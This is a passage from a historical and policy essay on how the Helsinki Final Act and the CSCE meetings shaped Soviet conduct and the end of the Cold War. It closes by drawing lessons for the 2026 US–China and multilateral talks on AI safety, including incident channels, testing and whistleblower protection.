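During Gorbachev's first year and a half in power, the people whom the Final Act was supposed to protect saw little change. Gorbachev met Reagan at Geneva in November 1985 and at Reykjavik the following October, and nuclear weapons dominated both summits. The Vienna follow-up meeting opened on 4 November 1986. Eduard Shevardnadze, the new Soviet foreign minister, used his opening speech to invite the signatories to a conference in Moscow on human contacts, information, culture and education. Western diplomats had been trying for over a decade to get Soviet officials to discuss these subjects. *Freedom and Security*, Hechenblaikner and Brait's collection of research on the Vienna meeting, includes a chapter by the historian Jussi Hanhimäki on how Soviet and American policy changed during the meeting.

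His delegation formally submitted the proposal on 10 December. That month Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, died in prison, which gave Western delegates good reason to doubt the invitation. Later that month Gorbachev allowed Andrei Sakharov to return from exile in Gorky, and during 1987 the authorities released many more political prisoners.

Economic need explains these releases least well, since a government saves almost nothing by freeing a few hundred people. Bargaining explains them better. A week after the Vienna meeting opened, US Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that "Deeds – emigration, specific cases – are our bottom line". The releases also came in stages. In August 1988 Warren Zimmermann, who led the American delegation in Vienna, was still asking at a congressional hearing why the Soviet government could not free all its prisoners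 of conscience. A leader acting on conviction alone might have freed them all at once, although a reformer with conservative colleagues might also have gone slowly. Gorbachev told those colleagues that a real détente with the West required releasing dissidents and opening up Soviet society. He could have made that argument whether he cared more about the dissidents or about détente.

The end of radio jamming is the step with the clearest link to the text of the Final Act. Gorbachev told the Politburo in private that Basket III obliged the Soviet Union to stop, so he was not saying it to impress foreigners. But this may not have been his own reason. He had already made glasnost, or openness, his policy at home, and a leader who wanted Soviet newspapers to discuss the country's failings had little reason to jam the BBC. The Final Act gave him an argument that conservatives found hard to answer,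 because Brezhnev had signed it and the 1977 constitution repeated its principles. The authorities reduced jamming in 1987, and Gorbachev announced its end in a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, when it could also earn him credit abroad.

Experts from the signatory states met in Bern in 1986 to discuss human contacts but failed to agree on a text. Gorbachev then relaxed Soviet travel restrictions unilaterally, Morgan writes, which suggests conviction, or at least a wish to end an embarrassing quarrel. Jewish emigration rose steeply only from 1987, as relations with Washington improved, so bargaining probably affected the scale of the change more than its beginning.

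Economic need matters most in explaining the inspections. Gorbachev's reforms required money that was going to the army and the arms industry, as Jonas Kaiser explains in another chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait. Inspections themselves saved no money, but Western governments would not have trusted an agreement to cut forces if they could not check it. This gives some support to Sempa's account of Reagan's pressure, since the arms race had created the costs that Gorbachev wanted to reduce. Conviction also played a part. Gorbachev ordered the army to comply with the new rules over the objections of the chief of the general staff, and he had begun to argue that no country could be secure by making its neighbours less secure.

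### The Stockholm agreement of 1986

The inspections came out of a separate conference in Stockholm, which the signatories had agreed to at the end of the Madrid meeting. It was meant to repair the Final Act's military rules on announcing manoeuvres and inviting observers. Governments had announced manoeuvres late, invited nobody, or turned down invitations without explanation. The Austrian journalist Andreas Unterberger accused the Soviet Union of stretching the wording to breaking point and repeated a story that its officers had handed foreign observers faulty binoculars.

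Measures meant to build confidence were giving each side new reasons for suspicion, and Western governments were partly to blame. West Germany accepted as observers at military manoeuvres only people already accredited to an embassy there, usually military attachés. The Final Act allowed this, but the Polish embassy in Cologne had no military department, and Poland complained in 1986 that the practice had kept its observers away for years.

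The United States at first opposed a separate conference on military security, which France and the Soviet Union wanted. According to Kaiser, Max Kampelman made American consent conditional on the release of prominent Soviet dissidents from prison and received assurances from Yuri Andropov, by then the Soviet leader. This exchange, two years before Gorbachev took power, opened the way to the negotiations that produced the inspections.

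The conference lasted from 1984 to September 1986. Its final document replaced the loose rules of 1975 with detailed ones on announcing manoeuvres and inviting observers, and gave signatories the right to inspect military activities on the spot. The Soviet Union had always condemned such inspections as "legalised espionage", and its agreement astonished Western delegates. The document came into force on 1 January 1987, two months into the Vienna meeting, so delegates there could see how each government kept its existing promises while they negotiated new ones. On the whole the inspections went smoothly. The recorded complaints were minor, such as a West German calculation that observers at a Swiss exercise in November 1988 had spent 13 hours watching soldiers and 36 hours on transport and the rest of the programme.

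### The Vienna agreement of 1989

The delegates in Vienna faced a larger military problem. Since 1973 the two alliances had held separate talks in the same city on reducing troops in central Europe, but after more than a decade they still could not agree on how many troops each side had. By an American estimate of 1987, the Warsaw Pact had about twice NATO's conventional strength. West German officials grew more anxious about this imbalance after the superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap the land-based intermediate-range missiles that had partly offset it. Soviet leaders wanted to cut spending and Western governments wanted a stable balance at a lower level, so both had reason to start new talks on conventional armed forces in Europe (CFE).

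They first had to agree on a mandate, which would set who would negotiate and about what. The Americans wanted to limit the talks to the 23 members of the two alliances. France objected strongly, as did the neutral states, which would have been excluded. The quarrel slowed the whole meeting until the summer of 1987. Under the compromise, the 23 would negotiate among themselves but report regularly to the other twelve signatories. The new talks would open at the same time as a second set, among all 35, on further confidence-building measures.

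The Soviet Union wanted the mandate badly, and Western governments used this as leverage. In December 1986 American officials made far-reaching human-rights concessions from the Warsaw Pact a condition for new arms talks, and by April 1987 French officials agreed. West German officials were less happy with the condition because their country would have been the battlefield in a war, and they did not want to risk the arms talks for other demands. Stefan Lehne, an Austrian delegate who later wrote a book on the meeting, argued that progress on either arms or human rights helped the other in Vienna, whereas at earlier meetings each had served mainly as a reason to block the other.

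In the autumn of 1987 Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, recommended putting off any decision about a conference in Moscow for as long as possible, to keep up the pressure. Besides their concern about prisoners, officials in Washington were cautious because they suspected Gorbachev of planning to leave the United States out of the "common European home" he had begun to speak of. America's allies were divided. On 1 July 1988 the West German and French foreign ministers, Hans-Dietrich Genscher and Roland Dumas, paid a surprise visit to Vienna to urge the negotiators to finish, while Britain and Canada continued to insist on full Soviet compliance first.

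Gorbachev's United Nations speech in December 1988 removed most of the remaining obstacles to agreement at Vienna. He ended the jamming of foreign radio broadcasts and promised to withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and take part in monitoring human rights. The Vienna meeting closed in January 1989 with a mandate for talks on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) and a procedure by which states could question each other about human-rights cases. Moscow got its human-rights conference, but as the last of three, after Paris and Copenhagen, so that Western governments could examine the Soviet record twice more before going there.

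### Oliver Bange's bargain

Oliver Bange describes in more detail the exchange of human-rights concessions for military security that Pap summarises. According to *KSZE* (Scherbakowa, Bange and colleagues, 2025), a fiftieth-anniversary issue of a German political journal, Soviet officials in Vienna privately told their East German colleagues in November 1987 that Moscow and Washington had reached an understanding covering all the negotiations then under way.

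The Soviet Union was to get the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, NATO's participation in talks on conventional forces, and the human-rights conference in Moscow. In return, the Warsaw Pact states would have to meet a list of humanitarian demands. They would have to let people leave their country and return to it, handle travel applications in writing, and give reasons for any refusal. They would also have to tolerate Helsinki monitoring groups and settle outstanding cases within six months.

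The East German leaders were horrified. Their state depended on controlling who left and who organised, and their main ally had offered to give up both forms of control without consulting them. Their delegates protested several times, which according to Bange had never happened before, and only Romania reacted similarly. The protests achieved little. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty in December 1987, and Moscow obtained the other two items in January 1989.

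American documents cast some doubt on how firm this understanding was. In the autumn of 1987 Powell advised that if the Soviets insisted on an answer about the Moscow conference, "our decision would be 'no'". In early 1988 his staff still recommended that the government neither accept nor reject the idea. The White House had evidently not committed itself when Soviet officials were describing a finished deal. Those officials may have presented American conditions as an agreement in order to make their allies give way, or the Americans may have accepted the outline and held out for better terms. In either case there was a real exchange of rights for security, but it need not have been the settled agreement that the East Germans thought they had been shown.

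Gorbachev had accepted inspections, let Sakharov go home and freed many prisoners before November 1987. He cannot have taken those steps as his part of an agreement that came later, though he may have hoped they would make one possible. Bange's evidence is strongest on why the Soviet government began to press its allies to loosen their controls. Gorbachev was still pressing them in July 1988, when he told Warsaw Pact leaders that avoiding "serious conversation about human rights" was a weakness of theirs.

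By the spring of 1989 the Soviet bloc had split. At a CSCE information forum in London, an East German official noted with dismay that Soviet, Hungarian and Polish delegates were calling for the greatest possible openness. The Hungarians publicly accused Romania of obstructing their journalists. That summer, East Germans who wanted to leave and those who wanted reform at home began to reinforce each other, and many in both groups knew from Western media what their government had promised.

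In the autumn of 1989 Moscow did not order its soldiers in East Germany to act against the demonstrators, as it had in 1953, and most East German soldiers saw no need to intervene either. Bange credits the long series of meetings with reducing fear between the two sides, which he considers a condition of the peaceful outcome. The claim is reasonable but hard to test, because Gorbachev had other reasons to keep his troops in barracks. He had abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, he was already withdrawing forces, and shooting demonstrators in Leipzig would have wrecked the arms talks in Vienna. This last reason, at least, comes from the bargain Bange describes. His account also fits East Germany best, because in Poland and Hungary debt and domestic opposition had been loosening party control for years.

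Selvage found that economic dependence restrained the communist security services in the early 1980s, and Bange shows that the wish for arms control had a similar effect a few years later. Bange's finding also changes the case for détente. In 1973 Gromyko wanted an agreement on survival kept separate from visas and family visits. By 1987 his successors needed an agreement on survival more than the West did, or at least more urgently, and Western governments would not keep the subjects separate. The human-rights gains came from the wish to avoid war and its expense, but only because Western governments attached conditions to agreement.

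### If there had been no conference

Morgan concedes in Diplomatizzando's roundtable that Gorbachev might well have carried out the same policies if the CSCE had never met, which is the best objection to Morgan's own view. He gives three reasons why Gorbachev adopted most of the Final Act: it fitted ideas he already held, complying was easier than resisting demands at home and abroad, and perhaps the document's vision persuaded him. Only the third reason, which Morgan offers tentatively, makes the text a source of Gorbachev's convictions.

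Niedhart thinks a weak economy and a costly empire were likelier motives than the Final Act. Vladislav Zubok objects on different grounds, calling Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history", meaning that nothing in the events of 1975 made it likely that such a man would take power. He also blames the rapid collapse on Gorbachev's badly managed reforms, which in his view exposed an unprepared society to a shock it could not absorb. If Zubok is right, Brezhnev's mistake at Helsinki mattered little, because a more cautious successor could have lived with the Final Act for many years, as Brezhnev had.

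The conference probably mattered more for the general rules than for individual cases. American officials raised the cases of prisoners and would-be emigrants with Moscow through ordinary diplomatic contacts as well as in Vienna, and Reagan would have asked about someone as famous as Sakharov in any case. It is much harder to see how the general rules would have come about without the conference. One of them, a duty to answer travel applications in writing, applied equally to Moscow, Prague and East Berlin, and two superpowers would be unlikely to put such a rule in a missile treaty. Diplomats had been drafting and redrafting these provisions since 1973, so the wording was ready when a Soviet leader was finally willing to accept it.

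Whatever his reasons for ending the jamming of foreign radio, Gorbachev could tell the Politburo that the Soviet Union was only keeping its word. Without Helsinki, he would have had to defend the step as a concession to the West or as his own idea, and conservatives could have attacked either more easily. There might also have been no equivalent of the Stockholm rules. The older troop talks had been going on since 1973 without producing one, and the Stockholm conference existed only because the Madrid meeting had called it.

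Imagining 1989 without the Final Act gives weaker evidence on either side about why communist governments fell. Poland had an organised trade union movement with millions of supporters, and KOR had grown out of strikes. Once Gorbachev made clear that he would not send tanks, the Polish government would have been in trouble with or without a conference. The breakup of the Soviet Union, which Zubok attributes to Gorbachev's economic and political failures, had even less to do with Basket III. On the American role, Hanhimäki writes that nobody can prove Western policy caused the change in Soviet conduct, but that Gorbachev did not carry out his reforms in isolation, and each of his statements on human rights strengthened the argument for full compliance.

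### China, which signed nothing

Zubok's comparison with China weakens the claim that shared standards brought communism down, because China's leaders rejected principles like those of the Final Act and kept power. In June 1989, while delegates in Paris were holding the first of the three human-rights meetings agreed at Vienna, the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. Zubok suggests that historians pay more attention to how Soviet leaders, unlike China's, saw themselves as Europeans.

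The comparison is flawed because Western governments never put similar pressure on China, a difference Zubok does not discuss. In the mid-1970s Kissinger called China "one of our best NATO allies" because it was hostile to the Soviet Union. The Carter administration, which named Soviet prisoners in Belgrade, set aside its concerns about Chinese prisoners when it established full diplomatic relations in 1979, and the Reagan administration continued the partnership. Chinese dissidents had no government signature to cite, no follow-up meeting to address and no foreign government eager to take up their cases. Because China also differed from the Soviet Union in its economy and its leaders, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

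China's example counts against the idea that trade and contact are enough, since China opened its economy without conceding political rights. Bahr's hope that contact would soften communist rule needed something more, and in Europe the CSCE provided a forum where governments had to discuss how they treated their citizens. Romania shows that the forum alone was not enough. Ceaușescu signed the Final Act in 1975, sent delegates to every meeting, and held on to power until an uprising overthrew him in December 1989.

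### The Charter of Paris

In November 1990 the leaders of the signatory states met in Paris for their first summit since Helsinki. Gorbachev had suggested the meeting, hoping to reach a major agreement on the future of Europe and to regain some control over German reunification. Morgan judges that he achieved only the first aim.

Germany had united six weeks earlier. Gorbachev had argued against a rapid union on Western terms, saying that a solution for the whole continent would be truer to the spirit of the CSCE. Others could cite the Final Act against him, because it recognised the right of peoples to decide their own political status, the right of states to choose their alliances, and the possibility of changing frontiers peacefully and by agreement. Soviet negotiators had accepted the clause on frontiers believing that Moscow would never consent to such a change. The clause did not bring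 about Moscow's eventual consent. Niedhart instead stresses the role of West German money, and in Zubok's summary he finds no sufficient proof that the Final Act influenced Gorbachev's decision to let a united Germany stay in NATO. But once Gorbachev had agreed, the decision could be carried out without breaking or amending the Final Act.

On 19 November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty, which limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. The six governments that had negotiated the German settlement waited until the CFE Treaty was signed before ratifying their own. Two days later all the participating states, including the Soviet Union, adopted the Charter of Paris for a New Europe, which committed them to democracy as their only system of government and to human rights as a basic responsibility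 of the state.

Drafting the Charter had taken a few months, compared with almost two years for the Final Act in Geneva. John Maresca, who led the American team and had taken part in the Geneva talks, recalled that the delegates now had "broad agreement about the basic underlying concepts". They no longer needed qualifiers such as "intend to facilitate" and "where necessary". Morgan calls the Charter the closest thing the Cold War had to a peace treaty, and it was the high point of the process that began at Helsinki.

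Despite the agreement, Gorbachev wanted the CSCE to replace the two alliances or stand above them, while the United States resisted any limit on NATO's freedom of action. Boris Yeltsin, the first Russian president, pursued a similar idea in the 1990s and also failed. Zubok notes that the Americans soon described the outcome as an American victory. President George H. W. Bush told Congress in January 1992, "By the grace of God, America won the cold war," and did not mention Helsinki. James Cameron, another contributor to the roundtable, wonders whether the failure to build a strong security organisation for the whole continent made the later breakdown worse, though he doubts that such an organisation could have worked.

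### What became of the gains

The conference that Shevardnadze had proposed in 1986 opened in Moscow in September 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart. Zubok finds it ironic that the governments of most of the fifteen states that emerged could guarantee neither political rights nor basic economic security. The gains still lasted in much of the former bloc. People in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and the Baltic states can vote governments out and travel without asking for permission.

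Russia's record is very different. The last members of the Moscow Helsinki Group had given up in 1982, after the KGB arrested the others. Former prisoners and returning exiles revived the group in 1989, and Lyudmila Alexeyeva later led it. Sakharov and others founded Memorial, which documented Soviet repression. In the anniversary issue she wrote with colleagues, Irina Scherbakowa, one of Memorial's founders, describes how these organisations lost their freedom. Many Russians associated the democracy of the 1990s with unemployment, crime and corruption, she writes, and came to see the end of the Cold War as a defeat. They elected Vladimir Putin in March 2000. In 2012, after mass protests against electoral fraud, the authorities introduced a law on "foreign agents", and after 2014 they applied it first to Memorial and then to the Moscow Helsinki Group. The Supreme Court dissolved Memorial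 in December 2021. In 2023 a Russian court also dissolved the Moscow Helsinki Group, after a lawsuit by the state.

Scherbakowa, who has lived in exile in Germany since 2022 and is not a neutral observer, writes that Russia now has more political prisoners than it did under Brezhnev, and that the harshest sentences of the 1960s to 1980s look mild beside those that Putin's courts impose. She compares the death of Vasyl Stus, a poet and member of the Ukrainian Helsinki group who died forty years ago in the Perm-36 camp, with that of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison in 2024. Memorial helped turn Perm-36 into a museum after 1991. The museum is still open, but managers loyal to the government have run it since 2014.

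The lack of a court to enforce the Final Act does not by itself explain this reversal, because Russia also spent years under a treaty that a court did enforce. As a member of the Council of Europe, it was subject to the European Court of Human Rights until the Council expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. Russians could bring complaints to the court, but that protection depended on their government's willingness to stay. The Soviet leaders of 1980 had also jailed their critics, but they still wanted Western recognition, credits and arms agreements enough to keep negotiating in Madrid.

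Russia has broken the Final Act's security rules as openly as its human-rights ones. It annexed Crimea in 2014, started a war in eastern Ukraine and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Principle III, which forbids seizing territory, was the clause Soviet diplomats had wanted most. The CFE Treaty's limits on conventional weapons are gone too. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2015 and formally left it in 2023.

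These wars have badly damaged the OSCE, which the signatories formed from the CSCE after a decision at Budapest in 1994. It grew to 57 participating states and more than 3,000 staff, observed elections and sent missions to the Balkans and the Caucasus. In March 2014, at Ukraine's request, it sent a monitoring mission to the east of the country. The mission eventually had up to 700 civilian observers, but it had to close after the invasion of 2022. Bradley Reynolds, also writing in the anniversary issue, says the tools the OSCE developed in the 1990s are largely frozen but could be used again if governments ever want to co-operate. The organisation still generally decides by consensus, as the CSCE did, so a government that has attacked its neighbour has a say in the response.

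The old methods no longer work, according to Bange, because all the arrangements that grew out of Helsinki assumed that every member had an interest in preventing a war in Europe. The Soviet Union had that interest in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened its leaders. Putin has repeatedly threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons, and Bange thinks that other governments can no longer count on Moscow to share responsibility for preventing a nuclear escalation. If he is right, the human-rights commitments have lost the bargain that supported them, because a state that does not much want an agreement to prevent war will not release prisoners or grant visas to get one.

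In November 2026 Moscow called for a settlement in the "spirit of Helsinki". Scherbakowa uses the same phrase for the Final Act's humanitarian promises, and believes that if Russia ever becomes part of a democratic Europe, the change will begin with reviving those promises. Johannes Piepenbrink, who introduced the anniversary issue, warned in 2025 that people who appeal to the spirit of Helsinki often forget that in 1975 the Soviet Union wanted to keep Europe's frontiers where they were, whereas Russia is now trying to move them. In Principle IV the signatories also agreed not to recognise any military occupation as legal, so a settlement that recognised Russia's conquests would contradict the text Moscow is invoking.

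## What the case suggests for AI diplomacy

The United States and China spent much of 2026 discussing a danger that neither can manage alone. The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, can find software flaws that human experts missed for decades, and criminals or hostile states could misuse a model built in either country. Several governments also fear that future systems could escape human control. The United States and China are seeking something close to a survival agreement, while other governments want a wider one that includes duties to the public. Diplomats in Geneva faced a similar choice between a narrow and a wider agreement in 1973.

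### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

An earlier attempt by American and Chinese officials to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, had gone badly. According to Scott Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its restrictions on exporting advanced chips.

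During Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails on AI and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments were quietly discussing guardrails anyway. By 26 September they had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

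Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither government's sentence about the channel defines "incident". Both texts schedule another round of the dialogue for November.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" at Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi's call for both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but no response from Trump on the subject. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects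 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders the same day that the United States opposed global rules on AI.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a firmer result the next day. He said in an interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. An agreement covering all major operations would go considerably further than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither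 government has explained how the new agreement would work.

Bessent and Xi also used different words. Xi spoke of human control over AI in general, and Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in major military actions. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a software-generated list of targets is involved, but few people would call that control. Diplomats in the 1970s spent months on the difference between "inviolable" and "immutable" frontiers because they had to agree on one text, which Trump and Xi have not yet had to do.

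Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Mistral AI from France. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or any Chinese company.

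The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three main commitments. The signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models and publish the non-sensitive findings. They accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role, and the companies commit to installing ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training. The signatories will also share information about serious incidents. Some of the clauses resemble Basket III in style. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

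Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Burnham also intends to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement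 on AI regulation* (2026).

### How much to put on the table

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for narrow talks. He thinks the 2024 meeting failed because the two sides had come to discuss different things. He would limit talks to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them, because both governments now accept that those risks are real. He rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He also considers a broad détente in AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

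Bessent similarly insists that the agreement on military decisions has nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Trump's position is even narrower because he objects to all global rules.

Singer does not discuss human rights, but his reasoning would apply to them, because a Chinese delegation that came to discuss dangerous models might well leave the talks if it was questioned about censorship.

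Supporters of a wider agenda are less united. The clearest example of putting rights first is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. China took no part in drafting it. In September 2026, 22 leaders, mostly from middle-sized countries, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before companies release models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and the use of AI in line with international law. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' current warnings make international legal regulation urgent.

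These people mostly want accountability, which overlaps with human rights but is not the same. The signatories of the Paris Declaration affirm accountability and promise to protect whistleblowers, but the words "human rights" appear neither in their text nor in Burnham's four guardrails. The governments that signed the Council of Europe's convention left national defence out of it and allowed themselves to exempt activities that protect national security. Governments have therefore discussed rights in one place and security in another. Western diplomats avoided this separation in 1975 by getting Principle VII into the same basket as the rules on frontiers and force.

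The history of détente supports Singer on one point. The Jackson–Vanik amendment contributed to the failure of the Soviet trade agreement, and before the Vienna meeting governments mainly used arms and human rights as reasons to block progress on each other.

However, Kissinger similarly worried that the European conference would harm the arms talks, and it did not. The superpowers negotiated SALT separately, so those talks could continue even if the wide agenda in Geneva failed.

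That arrangement is probably the most useful part of the Helsinki case for AI negotiators, though this is an inference from the history, since neither Singer nor the Paris signatories mention Helsinki. Washington and Beijing could keep the incident channel and any promise about military decisions free of other conditions, while a larger group of governments negotiated over testing, disclosure and the treatment of people who report dangers. The plan's weakness is that both Cold War superpowers took part in the wider Geneva talks, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing signed in Paris. The G20 is the only forum in Britain's plan that would include both. It works by consensus, as the CSCE did, so either could block the text.

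The Western Europeans could also withhold the summit that Brezhnev wanted. Britain has no equivalent in 2027, because the G20 leaders will meet whether or not they agree on AI. Some middle-sized countries do have something Beijing wants. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, and both restrict their sale to China. Singer's objection to trading chips for safety would presumably extend to these machines, and he has a point, since China would keep the equipment after any safety promise had lapsed, which makes it much riskier to trade than a summit.

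### Six features compared

Whatever influence the Final Act had on conduct came as much from the bargain around the text as from the text itself. The table compares that bargain with the two main sets of AI commitments made in autumn 2026.

| Feature | Final Act, 1975 | US–China statements, 2026 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side wanted | Moscow wanted recognition and a summit; Western Europe wanted human contacts and frontiers that could change peacefully | Beijing wants a stable relationship, and would like fewer chip controls; Washington wants its lead in AI, rare earths and exports | Governments want disclosure and testing; companies want predictable rules |
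| Packaging of subjects | Three baskets in one document, which all participants had to accept together | AI appears beside trade and military contacts, but no subject depends on another | AI only |
| Published text | One text, which every government agreed to publish | Matching national texts in September; separate accounts in November | One public text |
| Regular review | A meeting in 1977 to examine how governments had carried it out | A recurring dialogue to exchange views | No date |
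| Use by citizens | Principle VII and Basket III | Nothing addressed to citizens | Channels for whistleblowers |
| Economic dependence | The Soviet bloc needed Western credit, grain and technology | Each country needs goods that the other can withhold | Companies need access to the signatories' markets |

In Paris, companies agreed to accept scrutiny, and governments undertook to give them "legal certainty for their economic development". The agreement resembles one between regulators and an industry more than one between rivals, and no government had to concede anything to an opponent. This made it easier to reach, but it also means that no signatory is in the position of Brezhnev's government, which kept a promise it disliked because it valued the rest of the document.

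The closest parallel to Brezhnev's wish for recognition is in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi spoke at length about a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and called it a new positioning based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it. The account mentions AI in one sentence. If Chinese leaders value being treated as equals as much as they appear to, the action plan is where American negotiators could most plausibly ask for more on AI, though nothing in Xinhua's account indicates that they have.

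The Helsinki Final Act was a package, and no leader would have gone to Helsinki to sign only part of it. Listing AI and tariffs in one announcement does not link them in the same way. In 2026, the tariff talks could collapse without formally affecting the AI incident channel.

In practice the channel may not be so safe. China broke off several military and climate talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control consultations in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and the trade truce expires in January. Even if American officials keep AI separate from other disputes, Beijing may link them. The Soviet Union could not leave the CSCE without giving up the frontier clause, but Beijing could easily close an AI channel that offers it nothing else of value.

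The lack of a review is the easiest gap to fill. The Belgrade meeting is an encouraging precedent because its mandate was modest. It was only an "exchange of views", like the one Washington and Beijing have promised, but it covered how each government had carried out the Final Act, which was enough for Arthur Goldberg to challenge the Soviet Union on human rights. The signatories in Paris could easily add a similar clause, and Britain could write one into the Manchester Compact for South Korea to carry out when it takes over the G20 presidency.

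In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration from a British summit on AI safety. It lists the protection of human rights among the issues that need attention, but it includes no way to check compliance. Signing it required little of China, just as ratifying the UN covenants had required little of the Soviet Union. China may therefore object less to rights language in an AI text than Singer's reasoning implies, provided that nobody proposes to check compliance.

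The Paris Declaration gives citizens the most to work with. Its signatories commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. AI researchers would then be a little like Yuri Orlov, who needed other governments to pass on what his own refused to hear. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the American government did not sign. A researcher in San Francisco could take a warning to London or Paris, but whether an employer could punish them for it would depend on American law. The researcher could also quote the companies' own undertaking, which recognises the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". An engineer at a Chinese laboratory has neither of these options.

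The United States and China now depend on each other economically, and China could come close to halting American factories, which the Soviet Union could not do. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The White House was still working in September 2026 to restore shipments to what it called appropriate levels. Any American attempt to attach conditions to trade therefore risks Chinese retaliation.

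American chips are the obvious source of leverage, and Washington has been tightening its controls on them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access, including access through data centres abroad. Bessent said that China may still buy one advanced chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence, but that it had placed few orders because it is trying to build its own chips. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, the leverage will last for some time, but it depends on China wanting to buy American chips, and each refusal gives China another reason to do without them.

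Washington has already tried linkage on China once, under the Jackson–Vanik amendment. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made renewal of China's ordinary tariff rates depend on progress in human rights. A year later he conceded that China had not made significant progress overall, but he renewed the rates anyway under pressure from American companies that wanted access to the Chinese market. Soviet trade had never mattered enough to American business to produce that kind of pressure.

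### Where the analogy fails

#### Verification

Breaches of the Final Act were easy to detect. A woman refused an exit visa knew it, and so did her husband abroad. Relatives and court records could show who had been imprisoned. The arms agreements relied on satellite photographs, in which analysts could count missile silos. Inspectors cannot photograph an AI model's dangerous abilities, and its developers may not know about all of them. Singer calls existing tests nascent and largely unstandardised, and notes that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new capabilities. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on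 more powerful systems. A promise about human involvement in military decisions is even harder to check because the evidence is inside classified systems.

This difficulty changes the argument about scope. In the 1970s Western governments could observe Soviet missiles without help from Soviet citizens, so human rights were an additional demand. With AI, the people most likely to know that a laboratory has hidden a test result or disabled a safeguard are the people who work there. Protection for whistleblowers, public reporting of incidents and access for outside testers would help governments find out whether the parties were keeping to the narrow agreement. Negotiators who want to discuss only extreme risks therefore have a reason to include some accountability. That reason does not extend to all of Principle VII, because it would justify protecting a safety engineer who reports a dangerous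 model but not a novelist whom the state has banned.

Soviet leaders long objected to military inspections. Companies and governments can object to AI inspections in the same way, and with more reason, because a tester who examines a frontier model closely may learn how to build one. Singer would forbid the two sides from sharing their methods for extracting sensitive data from models, or specialised knowledge in fields such as biology.

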